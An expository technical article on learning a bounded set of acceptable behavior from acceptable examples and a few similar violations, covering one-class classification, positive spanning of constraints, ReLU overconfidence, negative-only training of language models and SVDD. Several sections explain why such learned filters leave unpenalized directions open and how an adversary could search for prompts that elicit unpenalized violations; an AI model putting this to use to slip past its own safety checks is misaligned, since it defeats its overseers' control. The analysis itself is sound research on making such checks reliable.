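# Estimating a bounded set of acceptable behavior from few, unrepresentative violations

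## The acceptable set, the data and the two errors

Estimating a set of acceptable behavior is a problem in statistics and machine learning. A learner, an algorithm that fits a rule to data, receives many examples of acceptable behavior and a few violations. From these it has to produce a region that contains acceptable behavior and excludes everything else, including kinds of misbehavior nobody has recorded yet. The problem is hardest when the recorded violations are all similar, because they then give information about only one side of the region.

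*One-Class Classification* (Khan and Madden, 2013) describes a standard case, machine monitoring. Engineers can easily measure a machine in normal operation, but most of its possible faults have never happened, and waiting for them would be expensive or dangerous. Researchers have studied the problem as one-class classification, novelty detection and anomaly detection. It also arises when engineers want a robot or a language model to stay within limits they can illustrate with examples but not write down in full.

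### Behavior as points in a space

The mathematical treatment describes each act with d numbers, its features, making it a point in d-dimensional space. For a car, the features might be its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. For a language model, they can be less tangible. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), for example, maps input-output pairs into a representation space and studies the region that examples of a given behavior occupy.

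The acceptable set A consists of the points that a system should allow, and every point outside A is a violation. Membership in A depends on what people ought to do, which can differ from what they usually do. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that a user can sometimes specify normality outright, as the law does, but that in most applications the analyst has to estimate it from data.

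Describing A as a set of points also assumes that the features determine whether an act is acceptable. If a harmless act and a harmful one have identical features, no region can include one and exclude the other. Even when the features differ, they may be poor guides. Ruff and colleagues point out that, in raw pixels, a dog and a cat with similar fur can be closer together than two cats of different breeds.

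A set is bounded if it fits inside some ball of finite radius. In a space of finitely many dimensions, a bounded set that also contains its boundary is compact. For example, the unit disc A, the set of all points (x, y) in the plane with x² + y² ≤ 1, is compact. Without its boundary circle, it would still be bounded but not compact. The half-plane of all points with x ≤ 1.5 also contains its boundary, but it is unbounded because it extends infinitely to the left. A classifier always has a boundary between what it accepts and what it rejects, but that boundary need not enclose the acceptable examples.

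Real features have limits, and Ruff and colleagues note that one can always assume some box of numerically meaningful values around the data. For the disc, let the box run from −5 to 5 in each direction, so its area is 100. Every region inside the box is bounded, but a region that fills most of it is bounded by the box rather than by anything the learner found in the data. The size of the region therefore matters as much as whether it is bounded.

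### Where the examples come from

Three probability distributions describe the data, in the notation of *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Acceptable examples come from Q, which has density h. The known violations, those available in training, come from V. The violations that occur when the system is in use come from W.

When V differs from W, the known violations are unrepresentative, or "biased negatives". The second term comes from *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* by Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama (2018). In their model, a hidden variable determines which violations can enter the training sample, so V is W restricted to part of its range. They give the example of a text classifier whose negative examples cover only a few topics. They argue that collecting a fully representative set of negatives is often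 the hardest step in such a project, while labelling a small portion of them is fairly easy. Bias can also be unintentional. For instance, healthy people who ask for a medical examination are not typical of healthy people in general.

It is unclear what one would sample from to get more representative violations. Ruff and colleagues consider labelled anomalies rarely representative of any "anomaly class", because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly. W may also change in response to the rule. In *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, which is mainly concerned with computer intrusion, El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010) let an adversary choose the distribution of attacks, possibly with knowledge of the learner's rule.

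### Two ways to be wrong

A learned region can produce two kinds of error. A false rejection occurs when an acceptable behavior falls outside the region, and its rate is the probability that a behavior drawn from Q falls outside. A false acceptance occurs when a violation falls inside the region, and its rate is the probability that a behavior drawn from W falls inside.

These plain names avoid confusion, because papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways. For El-Yaniv and Nisenson, a false positive is a legitimate user whom the system rejects, and a false negative is an intruder whom it accepts. Khan and Madden reverse the terms because they use "positive" to mean membership of the target class, so an outlier that the classifier accepts is a false positive. Lau and colleagues use "false negative" as El-Yaniv and Nisenson do, for an anomaly that a model treats as normal.

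Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A rule can avoid all false rejections by accepting everything, or all false acceptances by refusing everything. El-Yaniv and Nisenson make the problem definite by fixing a tolerance for false rejection, say 5%, and seeking the rule with the fewest false acceptances within that tolerance.

Only one of the two error rates can be measured. One can estimate the false-rejection rate by setting aside some acceptable examples and counting how many the rule rejects. Estimating the false-acceptance rate requires a sample from W. Khan and Madden conclude that nothing is known about how many outliers a classifier will accept when only examples of the target class are available. Testing on the known violations measures the acceptance rate under V, which can be zero while the rate under W is large.

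### Four sets that are easy to confuse

Methods often target a set other than A. Three common substitutes are the support of Q, a level set of Q, and the set where acceptable behavior is more likely than violation.

The support of Q is the smallest closed set that contains all of Q's probability. *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support* (Devroye and Wise, 1980) was an early proposal to use it. El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe the paper's estimate as the union of small balls around the examples, with a radius that shrinks as the sample grows, and say that a new point outside the union counts as an outlier. The support omits any part of A that never occurs in the data source. If all the acceptable examples come from the right half of the disc, the support is that half, and no number of further examples from the same source will recover the left half.

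A level set of Q contains the points where the density h exceeds some level ρ. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) stress in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that a density is always relative to a reference distribution, usually the uniform one. A level set is useful because it can be bounded even when the support is not. The support of a standard Gaussian is the whole real line, yet about 95% of the probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The drawback is that a level set can exclude rare but harmless behavior. Suppose that the density of acceptable examples is highest at the centre of the disc and falls to zero at the rim, in proportion to 1 − r² at distance r from the centre. The smallest region holding 95% of the probability is then a disc of radius 0.88, which leaves out 5% of the acceptable examples but 22% of the acceptable area.

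In the usage that Ruff and colleagues describe, a dog among cats is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly created breed is a novelty. If A is the set of cats, only the dog is a violation. The LaPerm is a cat in a region of low density, and the new breed is a cat outside the old support. Ruff and colleagues still use one name for all three because essentially the same methods detect them, by looking for points of low probability under Q. Such methods cannot distinguish the dog from the new breed.

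The opposite case is behavior that is common but unacceptable. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, a level set fitted to recorded traffic will contain speeding. Strictly, those records are not a sample from Q, because some are unacceptable, but in practice unnoticed violations do contaminate training data. Even a small share of violations can distort the estimated set if they are concentrated. Suppose 95% of the supposedly acceptable examples are spread evenly over the unit disc A, and the other 5% are one repeated violation, spread evenly over a disc of radius 0.1 around (−3, 0). The density at the violation is then about five times the density in A, so raising the level ρ to be more cautious would remove all of A before it removed the violation.

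Papers do not always distinguish the support from the level set. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* defines its behavioral region as the support, or in finite samples the high-density region. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) look for a simple set, where the probability that a new point from the distribution falls outside it is no more than a preset value. When that value is above zero, the set may be smaller than the support named in the title.

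The remaining substitute compares acceptable behavior with violations. El-Yaniv and Nisenson trace it to a 1975 paper by Minter, apparently the first to speak of "single-class classification". Write w for the density of W and π for the share of all behavior that is acceptable. Minter's rule accepts a point x when

π h(x) ≥ (1 − π) w(x),

that is, when an act with those features is at least as likely to be acceptable as not. This minimizes the total number of mistakes, which is a different aim from recovering A. Where the features fail to separate good acts from bad, a point at which four acts in ten are violations still passes.

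A larger difficulty is that the rule requires w, but the learner has only the known violations. Lau and colleagues show how using V in place of W can fail. Suppose the acceptable examples are healthy patients, described by their blood pressure, and the known violations are sick patients with high blood pressure. A new patient arrives with very low pressure. Few healthy patients have such a reading, but even fewer of the known sick patients do, so the ratio of the two densities is large and the rule classifies the patient as healthy. A level set would have flagged the patient, because it depends only on how rare the reading is among healthy patients. It is equivalent to the same rule with w replaced by a constant, which treats violations as equally dense everywhere.

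The main families of methods differ in the data they use:

- Enclosing sets, one-class SVMs (which learn a region holding most of the examples of a single class) and density level sets need acceptable examples only.
- Classifiers trained on known violations use examples from both Q and V, sometimes with artificial violations scattered over the space.
- PU learning uses acceptable examples and unlabelled data, in which acceptable behavior and violations are mixed; Hsieh and colleagues add biased negatives to these.
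- Conformal methods hold back some acceptable examples and rank a new point's score among theirs.

### A disc, a box and one kind of violation

In the earlier example of the unit disc in its box, suppose that the acceptable examples fill the disc and that every known violation lies at or very close to (2, 0). The simplest classifier separates the two groups with a straight line. The usual choice is the line with the widest margin, which is as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. The acceptable point nearest to (2, 0) is (1, 0), so the line is vertical at x = 1.5, half a unit from each.

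This rule accepts every acceptable training example and rejects every known violation, and fresh samples from Q and V would give the same result. But it also accepts everything to the left of 1.5, a strip 6.5 units wide and 10 high that covers 65 of the box's 100 units of area. The disc covers only 3.14 of those 65 units, so the rule accepts 61.9 of the 96.9 units of unacceptable area, or about 64%.

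The rate of false acceptance depends on W. It is also 64% if the violations met in use are spread evenly over the unacceptable part of the box. It is zero if they keep coming from near (2, 0), and 100% if they come from around (−3, 0). The training data would be identical in all three cases.

More dimensions make the mismatch far worse. Suppose A is the unit ball in ten dimensions instead of the disc, the box still runs from −5 to 5 on each axis, and the known violations lie two units from the centre along the first axis. The widest-margin boundary is still at 1.5 on that axis and doesn't depend on the other nine, so the rule still accepts 65% of the box. But A now fills only about 2.55 of the box's ten billion units of volume. The rule therefore admits about 2.5 billion units of unacceptable volume for each acceptable unit, compared with roughly 20 units of unacceptable area for each acceptable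 unit in the plane.

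## Why violations in a few directions leave the set open

In the disc example, the learned region stayed open on the left because every known violation lay on the right. One might hope that more violations would close the region, since each one removes part of it. Cheng (2026) defends a general version of this idea for language models in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*.

### The argument from prohibitions

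Cheng's paper is a position paper without new experiments. It compares two kinds of feedback: preferences, where a person picks the better of two responses, and prohibitions, where a person points out what is wrong with one. Cheng thinks no finite set of comparisons can capture human preferences, because what counts as better depends on context and on many interacting criteria. Prohibitions are supposed to be easier, for these reasons:

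1. Violations are discrete. Whether a response contradicts itself or contains malware is a yes-or-no question, and the answer does not depend on context or on the other prohibitions.
2. People can therefore, in principle, list them all.
3. Each prohibition removes part of the space of possible responses, and no later prohibition puts it back, so the allowed space only shrinks.
4. After enough prohibitions, any response still allowed is approximately acceptable.

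Step 4 would be true by definition if the list in step 2 were complete and everyone could apply it without error, because removing every violation leaves the acceptable set A. But the items on Cheng's list are categories. To apply a ban on malware, a system has to recognize all malware, including kinds that nobody has written yet, which again means estimating a region from examples. Some categories also depend on context. Revealing private information is one of Cheng's examples, but whether it is right to give out a phone number depends on whose it is and who asks.

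When the list is incomplete, the argument works only if step 4 follows from step 3, and it doesn't. Suppose the nth prohibition in the disc example reduces the allowed region to the points with x ≤ 1 + 1/n. Each of these infinitely many prohibitions removes something, but together they still leave the half-plane x ≤ 1. Inside the box of area 100, the allowed area falls from 70 towards 60, which is about 19 times the area of the disc.

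A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, but too many to remove one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in), there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Each prohibition therefore has to remove many responses at once. Cheng assumes that it does, writing that a single "undesirable" label excludes a whole region. But the label applies to only one response, and the size of the region around it depends on how the learner generalizes. Cheng also appeals to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a universal claim. One recorded violation does refute the claim that a region contains only acceptable behavior, but it does not help find the region's other violations.

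### How many linear constraints it takes

The most generous assumption is that each prohibition removes an entire half-space, as the straight line did in the disc example. After m prohibitions, the allowed region is

P = {x : aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m}.

The vector aᵢ is the normal of the ith constraint. It is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the forbidden side.

A non-empty P is bounded exactly when its normals a₁, …, aₘ positively span the space, meaning that every vector in the space is a sum c₁a₁ + … + cₘaₘ with no negative coefficients. Loosely, such normals provide some directional information into every half-space, which is how *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets* (Hare, 2015) describes minimal sets of this kind.

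To see that the condition is necessary, suppose the normals do not positively span. The sums with non-negative coefficients then form a closed convex cone that misses at least one point. A hyperplane through the origin separates that point from the cone, which means that there is a non-zero vector u with aᵢ·u ≤ 0 for every i. Start from any x in P and move along u for any distance t ≥ 0:

aᵢ·(x + tu) = aᵢ·x + t(aᵢ·u) ≤ bᵢ.

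Every constraint still holds, so P contains the whole ray and is unbounded.

Positive spanning is also sufficient for P to be bounded. If P were unbounded, it would contain a ray in some nonzero direction u, because every unbounded closed convex set does. The whole ray would satisfy every constraint, so aᵢ·u ≤ 0 for every i. If the normals positively span, then u = c₁a₁ + … + cₘaₘ with every cᵢ ≥ 0, and u·u is the sum of the terms cᵢ(aᵢ·u), none of which is positive. Then u must be zero, which is a contradiction, so P is bounded.

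At least d + 1 constraints are needed to bound the set. Fewer than d vectors, or d linearly dependent ones, do not span d dimensions even with negative coefficients. If d vectors are independent, the only way to write −a₁ in terms of them is to give a₁ a coefficient of −1, which is not allowed. *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (2026), which credits the systematic theory to Davis, gives d + 1 and 2d as the smallest and largest sizes of a positively spanning set with no superfluous member. In the plane, these sizes are 3 and 4, as in the sides of a triangle and a rectangle.

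In 100 dimensions, 101 well-placed constraints are enough to enclose a region, but that region may be much larger than the set it encloses. In ten dimensions, the unit ball has a volume of 2.55. The smallest regular simplex (the counterpart of an equilateral triangle) around it has 11 faces and a volume of about 14,700. The smallest cube around it has 20 faces and a volume of 1,024, still about 400 times the ball's volume. Both shapes are far smaller than the 6.5 billion units that the single constraint left open.

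The directions of the constraints matter more than their number. Suppose that behavior has 100 features and the normals all lie in the same five dimensions, because the known violations differ from acceptable behavior only in those five. Any vector v in the other 95 dimensions is perpendicular to every normal, so aᵢ·v = 0, and for any x in P, x + tv is also in P for every positive or negative t. P is therefore unbounded in those 95 dimensions, and no number of additional violations of the same kind would bound it.

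Such a rule can still catch some unfamiliar violations. Suppose the learner does perfectly in its five dimensions, accepting a point only when those five coordinates lie in the unit ball. A violation in a random direction has, on average, 5% of its squared distance from the centre in those dimensions, so the rule will usually reject it once it is about five units away. But the rule accepts a violation at any distance if it differs from the centre only in the other 95 dimensions. Assuming perfect learning in the five dimensions is also optimistic, because enclosing a region there takes at least six constraints facing different ways, and violations that all resemble one another would supply constraints on only one side.

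### Covering the directions without straight boundaries

Removing a half-space can rule out points far from anything observed. In the disc example, the rule uses violations near (2, 0) to forbid (2, 5) as well. A more cautious learner might treat a known violation as evidence only about similar directions from the centre of A. Suppose each violation lets it reject everything beyond some distance within a cone with a half-angle of 30 degrees. The cones must then cover every direction to bound the region.

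Comparing areas gives a lower bound on the number of cones needed to cover every direction. Each cone cuts a cap out of the unit sphere, and the rim of the cap has radius sin 30° = 1/2. A flat cut along the rim separates a convex piece of the unit ball, which fits inside a ball of radius 1/2 centred in the middle of the cut. A convex body inside another has the smaller surface area, so the area of the cap is less than that of a sphere of radius 1/2. Surface area in d dimensions grows with the (d − 1)th power of the radius, so each cap covers less than 1/2^(d−1) of the unit sphere. Covering the whole sphere therefore takes more than 2^(d−1) cones, even if they could be arranged without overlap.

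In ten dimensions that is more than 512 cones, and in 100 dimensions more than 6 × 10²⁹. Widening the cones to a half-angle of 60 degrees still leaves a minimum of about 1.5 million in 100 dimensions. Reducing the dimension is far more effective. If only five features matter and the learner knows which five, the bound for 30-degree cones drops to 16.

The difference between 101 half-spaces and 6 × 10²⁹ cones comes entirely from what the learner assumes about the shape of A, and the violations could be the same in both cases. If the violations all lie in a few directions, the region stays open under either assumption, because the cones leave most of the sphere uncovered and the normals of the half-spaces do not positively span the space.

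### What neural networks do far from their data

Neural networks can learn curved or bent boundaries, but a result proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives reason to doubt that these boundaries will wrap around the acceptable examples. The result applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space into finitely many polytopes, regions with flat sides, and its output on each one is a linear function plus a constant.

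As α grows, the point αx moves outward from the origin along a ray. Polytopes are convex, so the ray cannot re-enter one it has left, and after finitely many crossings it reaches a polytope that it never leaves. There, the score of each class k is α(vₖ·x) + cₖ. For almost every x, one class has the largest slope vₖ·x, so its lead over the others grows linearly with α. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, depends exponentially on the differences between scores, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1. With two classes and a lead of 0.5α − 3, for example, the network is 88% confident at α = 10 and 99.999% confident at α = 30. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same vₖ on a polytope, which Hein and colleagues regard as a very weak condition.

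The theorem doesn't determine which class the network predicts far out along each ray. If a network sorts behavior into "acceptable" and "violation", the accepted region is bounded only if the network eventually predicts "violation" along every ray. Within each polytope, the accepted piece has flat sides, so the positive-spanning condition applies to each piece separately. Training on known violations from a few directions may make the network predict "violation" along those rays, but it doesn't directly constrain the predictions along other rays.

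Hein and colleagues also tested trained image classifiers by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident in some class. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the median factor was 8.1. They then trained networks to be unsure about noise images, including noise altered to provoke as much confidence as possible. The median for CIFAR-10 rose to 45.3, so the overconfidence took more scaling to appear but did not disappear. The median for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, stayed at 9.9.

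The theorem does not apply directly to real images, because their pixel values are bounded, and the training worked better within those bounds. When the researchers projected the enlarged noise images back into the allowed range, the share that the CIFAR-10 network classified with confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. But noise is itself an unrepresentative negative example. The same network's average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which belong to none of its ten classes, was 0.764 with and without the extra training.

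*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that the theorem for ReLU networks does not automatically extend to networks with smoother units. In the paper's measurements, the output of a GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other. More elaborate measures of uncertainty don't solve the problem either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves, under certain assumptions, that for ReLU networks these measures also settle at fixed values far from the data.

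Successful remedies change the model so that its behavior far from the training data is fixed in advance. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks assign nearly equal probability to each class at large distances, because their units respond only near training points and all their scores fall toward zero. Other remedies keep the ReLU units and treat the network's weights as uncertain. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) uses a Gaussian distribution over the weights, so that a two-class network's confidence approaches a limit below 1 as distance grows. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) shows that this limit may not be the desired even split, because the score and its uncertainty both grow linearly with distance.

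Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, get the even split by adding a second network that estimates the probability that an input is of the familiar kind. When this probability is low, the combined model spreads its confidence equally over the K classes. The second network ends in a layer of ReLU units, whose outputs cannot be negative, followed by weights constrained to be negative. Along a ray, at least one ReLU output normally grows without limit, so the final score falls without limit and the confidence tends to 1/K. On CIFAR-10, the combined model's accuracy was 94.99%, against 95.01% for an ordinary network. The proof fails along any ray on which none of the ReLU outputs changes. Such rays are the neural counterpart of the 95 unconstrained dimensions, but Meinke and colleagues found none in the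 cases they checked. Their guarantee covers only the limit. For inputs at ordinary distances, the method still depends on a suitable collection of outside examples.

*Beyond the Simplex* (Sharma and Mourya, 2026) describes a more recent design that makes the accepted region compact by construction. Each known class has a prototype, a fixed point in the space of the network's internal features. The rule divides an input's distance to the nearest prototype by its average distance to the others and accepts the input if the ratio is at most a threshold θ < 1. Far from all the prototypes, the distances become nearly equal and the ratio approaches 1, so the rule rejects the input. Every accepted point lies within θD/(1 − θ) of its nearest prototype, where D is that prototype's average distance from the others. This radius is D for θ = 0.5 and 9D for θ = 0.9.

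This region is compact in the feature space, but the network may still map very unusual inputs into it. In tests on ordinary and medical images, the raw ratio typically did worse than nearest-neighbour scores and scores based on the classifier's outputs. So a rule with a bounded region can still be poor at telling acceptable inputs from others.

### Why penalizing mistakes can still work

The strongest objection to this geometric argument is that a language model does not choose evenly among possible strings. Pretraining has already concentrated its output on fluent and relevant answers. Cheng argues that negative feedback only needs to suppress the wrong answers among these, which shifts probability to the right ones. The set of strings that nobody has prohibited may be enormous, but the model hardly ever produces most of them.

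Cheng's main evidence is an experiment by Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems from a collection called MATH. For each batch, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program marked every answer as correct or incorrect. In the negative-only version, the researchers used just the incorrect answers and trained the model to make them less likely. They compared this with training on correct answers only and with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use both. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows on the MATH test problems:

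| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Negative-only training came within a point of the standard methods on single attempts and preserved more of the variety in the model's answers. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, it raised the single-attempt score from 6.1% to 10.0%.

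Zhu and colleagues explain the result by deriving how one training step changes the model's scores for the next token. If the model wrote a wrong token that had probability p, the step lowers that token's score in proportion to p(1 − p). It raises the score of every other token in proportion to pq, where q is that other token's probability. If the wrong token had probability 0.5, a sensible alternative 0.3 and an absurd one 0.001, the changes are in the ratio −0.25 to +0.15 to +0.0005. The absurd token stays improbable, although nobody has penalized it, because pretraining had already made it improbable.

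Suppose, as an idealized case, that 60% of a model's answers are acceptable, 30% are violations of a known kind and 10% are violations of other kinds. If training removes the known kind completely and leaves the rest in proportion, acceptable answers will rise to 86%, but the other violations will also rise, from 10% to 14%. The final rate of violations therefore depends on how much probability pretraining gave to the kinds that nobody penalized.

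In the mathematics experiment that share was small, because the incorrect answers were highly representative. The model produced them itself, so the violations in training had nearly the same distribution as those it would otherwise have produced later. There were also many of them, about 3,000 of the 8,192 answers in the first batch if the model did about as well on the training problems as on the test problems. The marking program could also recognize any wrong answer, including one of a new kind. A learner with only a few similar violations has none of these advantages.

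How well the method works also depends on how good the model already is. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and logic puzzles. On MATH500, negative-only training raised Qwen's score from 40.8% to 68.7%, close to the 71.0% it reached with both correct and incorrect answers. On the SynLogic puzzles, negative-only training left Qwen at its starting score of 1.5%, while correct answers alone raised it to 24.8% and both together to 42.6%. Llama fell from 0.8% to zero on the same puzzles with negative-only training. Wu and colleagues conclude that these methods bring out abilities a model already has. Their results do not fit this perfectly, since Llama was weak at mathematics and still gained slightly more on MATH500 from incorrect answers than from correct ones (4.4 points against 3.2).

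Even a strong model may need some positive signal to stay near its starting point. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably when negative-only training ran for hundreds of steps, but not when they added correct answers at a tenth of the weight. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studies models that search for information over several steps, and reports that their language deteriorated when negative signals dominated training. The penalty's formula also matters. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a common alternative, a penalty of −log(1 − p) on a token of probability p, destabilizes training when it is applied to tokens the model is almost sure of, such as punctuation. This penalty goes to infinity as p approaches 1, whereas the update that Zhu and colleagues analyse shrinks to zero.

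Another of Cheng's examples of negative-only training deliberately includes a positive component. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) use only harmful responses as human-labelled data, but warn that simply making these less likely causes "catastrophic unlearning" and leaves the model useless. Their method therefore also trains the model towards responses it generates itself, which serve as an anchor.

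These experiments support the claim that penalizing a capable model's own mistakes can make such mistakes rarer while the model stays close to its pretrained behavior. This claim is narrower than Cheng's, and the experiments do not show that the set of permitted responses has become approximately acceptable. The difference matters most when an adversary like the one El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe is looking for violations. A violation that nobody penalized may be very unlikely in response to ordinary requests, but the adversary can search for prompts that make it likely.

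## Smallest enclosing sets and one-class SVMs

Known violations from only a few directions leave the estimated region unbounded, but a learner can bound it using acceptable examples alone, by accepting little or nothing beyond them. This is easy because any finite set of examples fits inside a ball. Getting the region's size and shape right is harder and depends on what the learner can assume about A.

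### The smallest box

Suppose A is a box with sides parallel to the axes, so each feature has its own acceptable range regardless of the others. The learner finds the smallest and largest value of each feature among the acceptable examples, and accepts a new point if all its features fall within those ranges. The learned box lies inside A because it is the smallest such box containing the examples, and A also contains them. It therefore never accepts a violation, whatever W is.

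It can still reject acceptable behavior near the edges of A. A short argument bounds how often this happens:

1. Along each of the 2d faces of A, mark off a slab just thick enough to have probability ε/(2d) under Q.
2. If every slab contains an example, the learned box reaches into all of them. Whatever it leaves out of A then lies in the slabs, so the false-rejection rate is at most ε.
3. The probability that n independent examples all miss a particular slab is (1 − ε/(2d))ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/(2d)).
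4. The probability that they miss at least one of the 2d slabs is therefore at most 2d·e^(−nε/(2d)). This is no more than δ once n ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ).

With d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 400 × ln 400, or about 2,400 examples. In 100 dimensions it gives about 33,000, which is still manageable.

The guarantee against false acceptance does not hold if A is not a box. Suppose the acceptable examples include a car doing 120 km/h with 80 metres to the vehicle ahead, and another doing 20 km/h with 5 metres. The smallest box then also contains the unsafe combination of 120 km/h with 5 metres. If A is the unit disc, the smallest box approaches a square of area 4 as examples accumulate, so it wrongly accepts corners with a total area of 0.86. This excess grows quickly with the dimension.

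### Convex sets

A weaker assumption is that A is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The learner can then accept the convex hull of the examples, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels* (2012) describes the hull as a natural estimator of a convex support, with known rates of convergence. The hull lies inside A, so the learner never accepts a point outside A. If the learner knows only that A is convex, any larger region could include points outside A, since A might be the hull itself.

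In many dimensions, however, the hull can be tiny. If A is the unit ball in d dimensions, the hull of n examples fills at most n/2^d of its volume. With the origin at the centre of A, the segment from the origin to each example xᵢ is the diameter of a ball. This ball has radius at most 1/2, so its volume is at most 1/2^d of A's. The n balls together cover the hull. If a point y in the hull lay outside all of them, then y·xᵢ < y·y would hold for every i. Since y is a weighted average of the xᵢ, averaging these inequalities with the same weights would give y·y < y·y, which is impossible.

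In 20 dimensions, the hull of 1,000 examples therefore fills less than 0.1% of the ball. If acceptable behavior is spread evenly over A, the rule rejects more than 99.9% of it. In 100 dimensions, the hull of even a trillion examples would fill less than one part in 10¹⁸ of the ball.

A learner could do much better here by guessing that A is a ball and estimating its centre and radius. But Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, prove that no method does well on every convex set. They measure the difference between two sets as the share of the larger one that lies outside the other. For any error ε between 8/d and 1/8, a learner needs at least 2^Ω(√(d/ε)) random points from A to get within ε with probability above one half. The Ω means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to √(d/ε), with an unspecified constant, so the theorem does not give a number of examples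 for a particular d.

Their proof starts from the cross-polytope, the n-dimensional counterpart of an octahedron, which has 2ⁿ faces. Attaching a low pyramid, or "peak", to any selection of these faces leaves the body convex. In 20 dimensions, the cross-polytope has about a million faces. If half of them have peaks, the peaks together make up about 2.6% of the body's volume. A sample of 1,000 random points will then land in about 26 peaks and provide no evidence about which of the other faces have one.

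Getting the peaks wrong in one such body is a small error because the peaks have so little volume. Goyal and Rademacher enlarge the error by combining k bodies into one in kn dimensions. A point belongs to the combined body only if each of its k blocks of coordinates belongs to the corresponding small body, so the errors compound. They use error-correcting codes to choose a huge family of combined bodies that barely overlap. Any good approximation would therefore identify one member of the family exactly, and a counting argument shows that this requires a sample of nearly 2ⁿ points.

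The bound still holds if the learner can also choose points and ask whether each is acceptable. So the worst case remains exponential even when someone deliberately looks for violations in directions the learner chooses. Goyal and Rademacher also cite an almost identical bound by Klivans and colleagues for labelled examples drawn from a Gaussian distribution, both inside and outside the set.

The size of A can be just as hard to estimate. Eldan (2009), in *A Polynomial Number of Random Points does not Determine the Volume*, proves that no polynomial number of random points is enough to estimate the volume of every convex body to within a constant factor. His proof cuts random pieces off a ball in two different ways, producing bodies with very different volumes but nearly indistinguishable samples. More computing power would not help, because the sample does not contain enough information.

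These are worst-case results, and some convex shapes are much easier to estimate. Besides boxes with sides parallel to the axes, Goyal and Rademacher mention an earlier polynomial-time algorithm for parallelepipeds, which are tilted or sheared boxes. A practical method needs some assumption of this kind in addition to convexity. It may also need to drop convexity, because acceptable behavior can form separate groups with violations between them.

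### Support vector data description

The simplest shape after a box is a ball. Its weakness is that one unusual example can make it much larger, so it helps to allow a few examples to fall outside. This is the idea of support vector data description (SVDD), a method that Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, take from their own earlier work. With centre a and radius R, it solves this problem:

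minimize R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to |φ(xᵢ) − a|² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

For an ordinary ball, φ(x) = x. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i's squared distance from the center exceeds R², and the parameter ν, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily slack is penalized.

Solving the problem directly requires the coordinates of φ(x). The standard alternative is its dual, which assigns each constraint a weight αᵢ ≥ 0. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives three conditions: the weights add up to 1, none exceeds 1/(νn), and the centre is the weighted average a = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ). Substituting these leaves a problem in the weights alone:

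maximize Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y) is called the kernel. Since only k appears, one can choose a kernel without ever computing φ. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/(2σ²)), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards zero over a distance set by the width σ. The method still fits a ball in the space that φ maps to, but in the original space the accepted region can be curved or consist of several pieces.

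The parameter ν is both an upper limit on the share of training examples rejected and a lower limit on the share that are support vectors. Support vectors are the examples with non-zero weight, and they alone determine the region. Both limits follow from the weights, which sum to 1. An example strictly inside the ball has weight zero, one outside has the maximum weight, and one on the boundary can have any weight in between. Suppose n = 1,000 and ν = 0.05, so the maximum weight is 1/50 = 0.02. At most 50 examples can fall outside, because 51 would have a total weight of 1.02. At least 50 must be support vectors, because 49 could have a total weight of at most 0.98.

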